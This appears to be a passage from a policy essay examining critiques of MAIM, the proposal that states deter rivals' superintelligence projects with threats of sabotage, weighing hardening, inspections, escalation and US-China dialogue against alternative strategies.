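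A state that fears sabotage might put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks. Foreign spies would then struggle to learn whether the project was still catching up with public models or had begun doing research that no human could match. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable balance of sabotage threats requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Burying and disconnecting the computers would deprive the rival of both.

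Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such protection would be slow and expensive, and would take resources from research and development. Delaney thinks the lost time might let China catch up. He also suggests that China could plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim that it had, to make the United States afraid to use them for military purposes, a fear that burying the datacentre would not remove.

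These drawbacks should discourage a leader that is only a few months ahead, but they matter less for protection that a developer wants anyway. Any company that tries to keep criminals and terrorists out of its systems will also make them harder for foreign governments to enter, and it is hard to see how the company could stop improving its security at the point where only superpowers can get in. Delaney recommends that supporters of MAIM oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor AI projects and hack them if necessary. It would be hard to persuade a company whose models are worth stealing to accept this.

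Hendrycks and Khoja would also treat hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. This inference seems hasty, because a state that only feared further sabotage might fortify its project too. Kreps cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on this problem, known as the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself can make others feel less safe, especially when they cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. A refusal to allow inspections would be better evidence of hostility, though a frightened government might also refuse if it thought the inspectors would reveal targets for sabotage.

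*Against racing to AGI* warns that hardening may also leave a rival with missiles as its only threat. Delaney mentions a more extreme option, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse could damage datacentres and power grids across the United States and set AI development back by years.

Threats of retaliation have a different weakness. They work best against a missile strike, which the victim can trace, but are much less credible against limited or deniable attacks, according to the introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, which summarises Karl Mueller's chapter. A promise of massive retaliation might therefore push China towards hacking, and better security might push it towards missiles. If the United States did both, a frightened China would have few mild options left.

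A defender of MAIM who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article calls the promise of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. The commenter suggests that states could threaten to attack any large underground datacentre while it was still being built. Mazarr thinks that resilient AI projects would make the world more stable, as do Frelinger and Mueller. A finished bunker might discourage attacks, but building one could take years, and a laggard that saw the digging would know roughly how long it had left to strike.

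## Does MAIM create the danger, or does the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. States would face those dangers even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but without clear warnings, talks or inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja call this default "unstructured preemption" and argue that MAIM's measures would make it more stable. Their reply appeared in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, which also published Arnold's critique. Hendrycks is the magazine's editor-in-chief and directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds it.

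The reply claims that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. It also claims that announcing the threat of sabotage and keeping AI projects easy to damage each make that temptation less dangerous. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the other two.

### Would states attack one another's projects anyway?

Some evidence suggests that a government losing the AI race would at least consider attacking the leader. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players take the parts of governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), published a few days before the MAIM proposal, reported that governments falling behind in the game sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The game may overstate the danger, because players lose nothing real by starting a war, but these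 players did not get the idea from MAIM.

Root's formal models also support this view. In the simplest one, which lasts a single round, the United States and China sabotage each other. Neither can make a threat in advance, so the sabotage results entirely from the payoffs. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons" or repeated rounds makes the rivalry even less stable, even though repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also grants that a balance of sabotage threats may be the default.

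But real governments have shown little sign of this so far. Abecassis asks in the MIRI essay why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. The lack of observed cases is fairly weak evidence, since successful covert sabotage would be hard to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to expect continued restraint: leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. It also warns that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

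Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the first state to build AGI would probably gain less than people assume, because militaries adapt to their opponents and decisive victories between great powers are hard to achieve. If policymakers believed this, they would have less reason to hide or rush their projects.

These doubts count against the claim that states will be tempted, as do Wildeford and Delaney's argument that governments would be reluctant to bomb a datacentre and Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will come gradually. Arnold's argument about observation does not count against it, because a government could misread its rival's datacentres just as easily without MAIM. The reply is right on this point, but Hendrycks and Khoja go too far when they add that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative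 measures. In the example of the laggard, a rational government often did better to wait, and one that feared escalation enough never attacked.

### Does announcing the threat make it safer?

*Superintelligence Strategy* changed its wording from states carrying out sabotage to states threatening it. The original executive summary, which Hendrycks reproduced in his March 2025 LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The revision of 14 April says they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

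The new sentence gives the developer a chance to stop before anyone attacks. It also narrows the target from competing projects to destabilising ones. But the revised abstract still uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", and the chapter on MAIM still predicts that states will disable threatening projects instead of waiting. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* includes both threats and attacks, saying that rivals would probably "threaten or employ preventive sabotage".

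A prediction that states will attack supports only the claim that they are tempted to. Announcing the threat helps only if the leader hears it and changes course before the laggard acts on it.

Whether an announcement would help depends a good deal on what governments already believe. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military hackers need little prompting to prepare attacks on them. If so, keeping quiet would only leave the leader unaware of a danger it already faced. In the leader's example, a hazard of about 2% a month was enough to make rushing the better choice. If foreign hackers would impose that hazard anyway, announcing the threat need not increase it.

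Mazarr, by contrast, thinks that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently expects a sudden, decisive moment. If so, talk of MAIM could spread the fear it is meant to manage. A LessWrong curator similarly complained in a comment under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that the paper presents outcomes it advocates as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Hendrycks and Khoja's own argument partly supports this complaint. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage as security officials come to understand the stakes. In proposing MAIM, then, they are partly describing what governments believe and partly trying to change it.

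An announced threat could also pressure the government that makes it to attack. A laggard that has promised to stop any intelligence recursion will look weak if it sees signs of one and does nothing, so it might attack on evidence it would otherwise have thought too thin. Mazarr's complaint that MAIM would lock in a threat to start a war "over ambiguous conditions" applies here, and pointing out that races are dangerous anyway doesn't answer it. If the red line were deliberately vague, the laggard could hold back without losing face, but the leader would know less about what to avoid.

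### Do the stabilising measures make it safer to wait?

Clear escalation ladders would help both sides somewhat. A laggard with mild options does not have to begin with missiles, and a leader that recognises a small attack as a warning has less reason to hit back hard. But escalation ladders would not extend the time in which the laggard can still stop the leader.

The paper's advice on cyberattacks is also in tension with its advice on escalation ladders. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways of hacking AI projects so that they can avoid using missiles. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for bad luck may lose months of work without receiving a warning. Cyberweapons can also stop working once the target fixes the flaw they exploit, which gives their owner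 a reason to use them early.

Inspections would do the most to make waiting attractive, and they would not have to be perfect. In the laggard's example, striking at once was worth 5, and a later strike had a 0.4 chance of success. Suppose inspectors detect a real breakaway with probability *d* and raise a false alarm with probability *f*, and the laggard strikes only if they raise an alarm. Waiting is then worth 9*d* − 7*f*. If inspectors detect 90% of breakaways, waiting is better than striking at once as long as the false alarm rate is below about 44%.

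The inspectors would have to be much more accurate if the chance to strike were disappearing faster. If a later strike had a 0.3 chance of success, waiting would be worth 6*d* − 7*f*, and the same inspectors could raise false alarms only about 6% of the time.

An inspection might also help an attacker choose targets. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AIs could examine code and commands inside a datacentre and report only whether it was following the rules. They admit that this is speculative. If the method worked, a leader could prove that a datacentre was running only consumer services without showing a rival how to disable it.

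Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building datacentres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. This would make a laggard somewhat more likely to attack, because a strike that kills fewer people is also less likely to bring severe retaliation. If remote siting halved the harm that the laggard expected from a strike, from 10 to 5, it would wait only if a later strike still had at least a 0.38 chance of success, up from 0.27.

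If the leader held back from hardening its AI project against attack, the laggard would have longer to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this restraint to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's weapons. But the superpowers still protected the weapons they would retaliate with, which made it safe for them to wait. A leader that leaves its AI project exposed has no such protection for it, so even if the exposure reassures the laggard, the leader may still want to finish quickly. This is the main weakness in the claim that vulnerability makes the race safer.

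States could at least check whether a rival was building bunkers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacentre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Better software security is much harder to see. Hendrycks, in his LessWrong post, prioritises security against terrorists and insiders over security against superpowers, which he calls a daunting task. Companies could follow this advice for some time before their defences began to shut out foreign governments.

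### Can a threat win the inspections it depends on?

Abecassis argued that the reasoning is circular, because a state needs inspections before it can properly use the threat that is supposed to secure them. In the MIRI essay, he considers one way out: a state could threaten things it can find without inspections, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented, and that governments would have reason to resist such blackmail. Any openness won by coercion would also need very careful checking.

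Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to be more gradual. Each state would begin with its own spies and hackers and with deliberately ambiguous red lines. Because an all-out race would be so dangerous, states would come to prefer a system that let them see into each other's projects. The threat of sabotage would give them a strong enough reason to accept inspections. If a red line at a recursion turned out to be too late, the same inspections could help enforce an earlier one.

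This answers the charge in principle, since a laggard with only a rough idea of what a datacentre is doing can still frighten its owner into letting inspectors in. But the laggard would have to rely on its worst information at the beginning, when a mistake is most likely. It might also have little time to gather better information if OpenAI meets its target for an automated AI researcher.

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish minimal forms of MAIM, which need no new treaties, from more stable forms with verification and enforcement. The evidence that MAIM is the default mostly applies to the minimal forms, but the best arguments that MAIM would be safe apply to a system with inspections, which nobody has built.

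### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have started to build some of the communication that MAIM requires. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

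An incident channel could be useful if a training run failed and the developer suspected sabotage, because the developer's government could ask questions before retaliating. But neither side would learn from it which projects would provoke an attack, or how severe an attack would be. The Chinese phrase about human control comes closer to a red line, since an intelligence recursion would remove people from AI research, but neither side can check whether the other is complying.

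### Would the alternatives calm a frightened laggard?

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt. Mazarr emphasizes resilience most and admits that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem on their own.

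A frightened laggard might well break a promise not to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect states to break agreements to halt AI development unless someone can verify them and threaten force. A promise from the leader could do more good. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, even if it had AI that would let it overpower them. But Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would take any comfort in American assurances.

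But the assurances could help even if the laggard did not completely believe them. In the earlier example, a laggard that had to act now or never would strike if it put the chance of a breakaway above 0.2. If assurances halved the loss it expected from a breakaway, from 100 to 50, that threshold would rise to 0.4.

Resilience would discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. The formula for a nuclear first strike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a rough idea of the effect. If the attempt itself counts as a loss of 10, and a disaster after failure as a further loss of 100, cutting the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the gain needed to justify an attack from 37.5 to 175. But the laggard would still be frightened, and it might attack while the leader was building its defences.

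Mazarr again answers that progress will be gradual. He allows that one profound threshold could change this, and that false beliefs about such a threshold could also be dangerous. Resilient Equilibrium would therefore work best in the gradual race he expects. In a sudden race, a laggard could rely on little except the leader's promises and any resilience it had built.

The AGI Rideout strategy gives the laggard more reason to wait, but only if the laggard is the one following it. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop a resilient AI sector and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have much less reason to attack beforehand, and it would not need to trust the rival or inspect its datacentres. Of the three alternatives, this is the closest to what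 a second strike does in a nuclear crisis.

A laggard's defences may not keep up with a rival's superintelligence. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power suggest that the laggard might keep its most important defence, the ability to retaliate, but this would not reassure a government that expected AI to bring a strategic monopoly. If only the leader followed the Rideout strategy, the laggard would find the leader's project harder to stop and feel no safer.

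Abecassis's earlier red lines, at chipmaking or concentrated computing power, would give a frightened laggard time to investigate and negotiate before it acted. But earlier lines also cover more ordinary activity. Both countries already have large datacentres, so they would have to agree on limits for an industry in which companies have invested enormous sums. A laggard might also want to enforce those limits simply to hold back a competitor. An attack at that stage would be hard to justify, because the leader could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was years away from superintelligence.
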